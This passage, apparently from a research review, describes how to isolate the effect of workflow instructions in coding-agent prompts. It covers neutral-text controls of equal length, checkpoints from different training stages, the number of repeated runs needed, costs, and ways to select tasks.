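To isolate the prompt's effect, an experimenter would keep the same version of the harness, including its tools, context handling and limits, and change only the prompt text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* calls for such experiments. Each model would attempt every task under three prompts: one with the workflow, one without it, and one with neutral text of the same length in its place. All three would keep the tool syntax and the instructions for submitting a patch, since an agent without those could fail for reasons unrelated to the workflow.

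If S is a model's score, the three prompts give

total effect = S(workflow) − S(no workflow)

content effect = S(workflow) − S(neutral text)

length effect = S(neutral text) − S(no workflow)

The workflow's total effect is the effect of its content plus the effect of the extra length. If model B from the invented example scored 49% with neutral text, the content would raise the score by 9 points and the extra length would lower it by 1, for a total gain of 8.

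Comparing results with and without a skill does not show whether the skill's content or the added text made the difference. Testing an irrelevant skill as well helps separate the two. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) compared web development skills with irrelevant skills of equal length. For some models, the irrelevant text reproduced most of the loss caused by the real skill. For others, length made no difference, but the skill's content lowered success by 1.1% to 1.4%. In *SkillCenter* (2026), skills selected by keyword search never outperformed irrelevant ones.

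*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used instructions for setting up an office-supply station as its neutral text, keeping them within 1% of the real skills' length in tokens. This controls for procedural format as well as length, but an irrelevant procedure may distract a coding agent more than irrelevant facts would. Testing one control of each kind would show whether this matters.

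The experiment also needs several models, preferably including checkpoints (saved copies) of the same model from different stages of training. *CodeMidas* (2026) compared early and late checkpoints from reinforcement learning. On three outside benchmarks, later checkpoints explored the code more before the first edit, but how their verification changed depended on the benchmark. Running such checkpoints with and without a workflow in the prompt would show whether the workflow becomes less useful as the model learns to follow those steps without being told.

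Thangarajah and colleagues' planning experiment comes close to this. In Claude Code, asking for a plan before the work raised the score by 5.4 points before fine-tuning and by 3.0 points afterwards. A smaller gain after fine-tuning is what one would expect if training had partly replaced the request, but the 2.4-point difference between the gains is well within the noise of single runs. The request also added a separate planning phase, so the prompt's text was not the only change.

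Repeated runs are especially important for interactions. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take 9 runs per prompt. By the same calculation, detecting a 2-point difference between the effects on two models would take 18 runs for each prompt on each model. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in robot software, shows how much results can vary between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60.2% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 51.7% in all three.

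*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the structure of instruction files over 1,650 sessions and found no detectable effect on whether agents followed the instructions. The data favoured no effect over a specified alternative by roughly 10 to 1 for file size and roughly 19 to 1 for conflicting instructions. These ratios are evidence that the two factors don't matter, which makes them more informative than a non-significant result from one run, but they concern adherence, not the number of tasks solved.

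Finally, the experimenter should report behaviour, outcome and cost for every combination. Liu and colleagues' experiment with eight repair plans has fixed tools and several models, and Chen and colleagues' experiment on writing tests covers behaviour, outcome and cost. Both lack neutral text and have too few repeated runs.

The full experiment would be affordable for smaller models. Running each of 500 tasks 18 times with each of three prompts makes 27,000 runs per model. At the per-task costs with planning in the table above, that would be about $2,400 for Nemotron-3 30B, $9,200 for the 120B model and $63,000 for the 550B model. Bulut shows that an agent's full score can be estimated from 25 well-chosen tasks with an average error of 3.2 points, but that is too imprecise for measuring most prompt effects.

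A better way to save money may be to leave out tasks whose outcome never changes. In *Robo-SWE*, 83 of the 236 tasks succeeded in all 15 main runs and 81 failed in all of them, leaving 72 that varied. The experimenter would have to select tasks using separate earlier runs, to avoid favouring one of the prompts, and then convert the result back to the full benchmark. An 8-point gain on those 72 tasks would be only a 2.4-point gain on all 236 if the other outcomes stayed the same.
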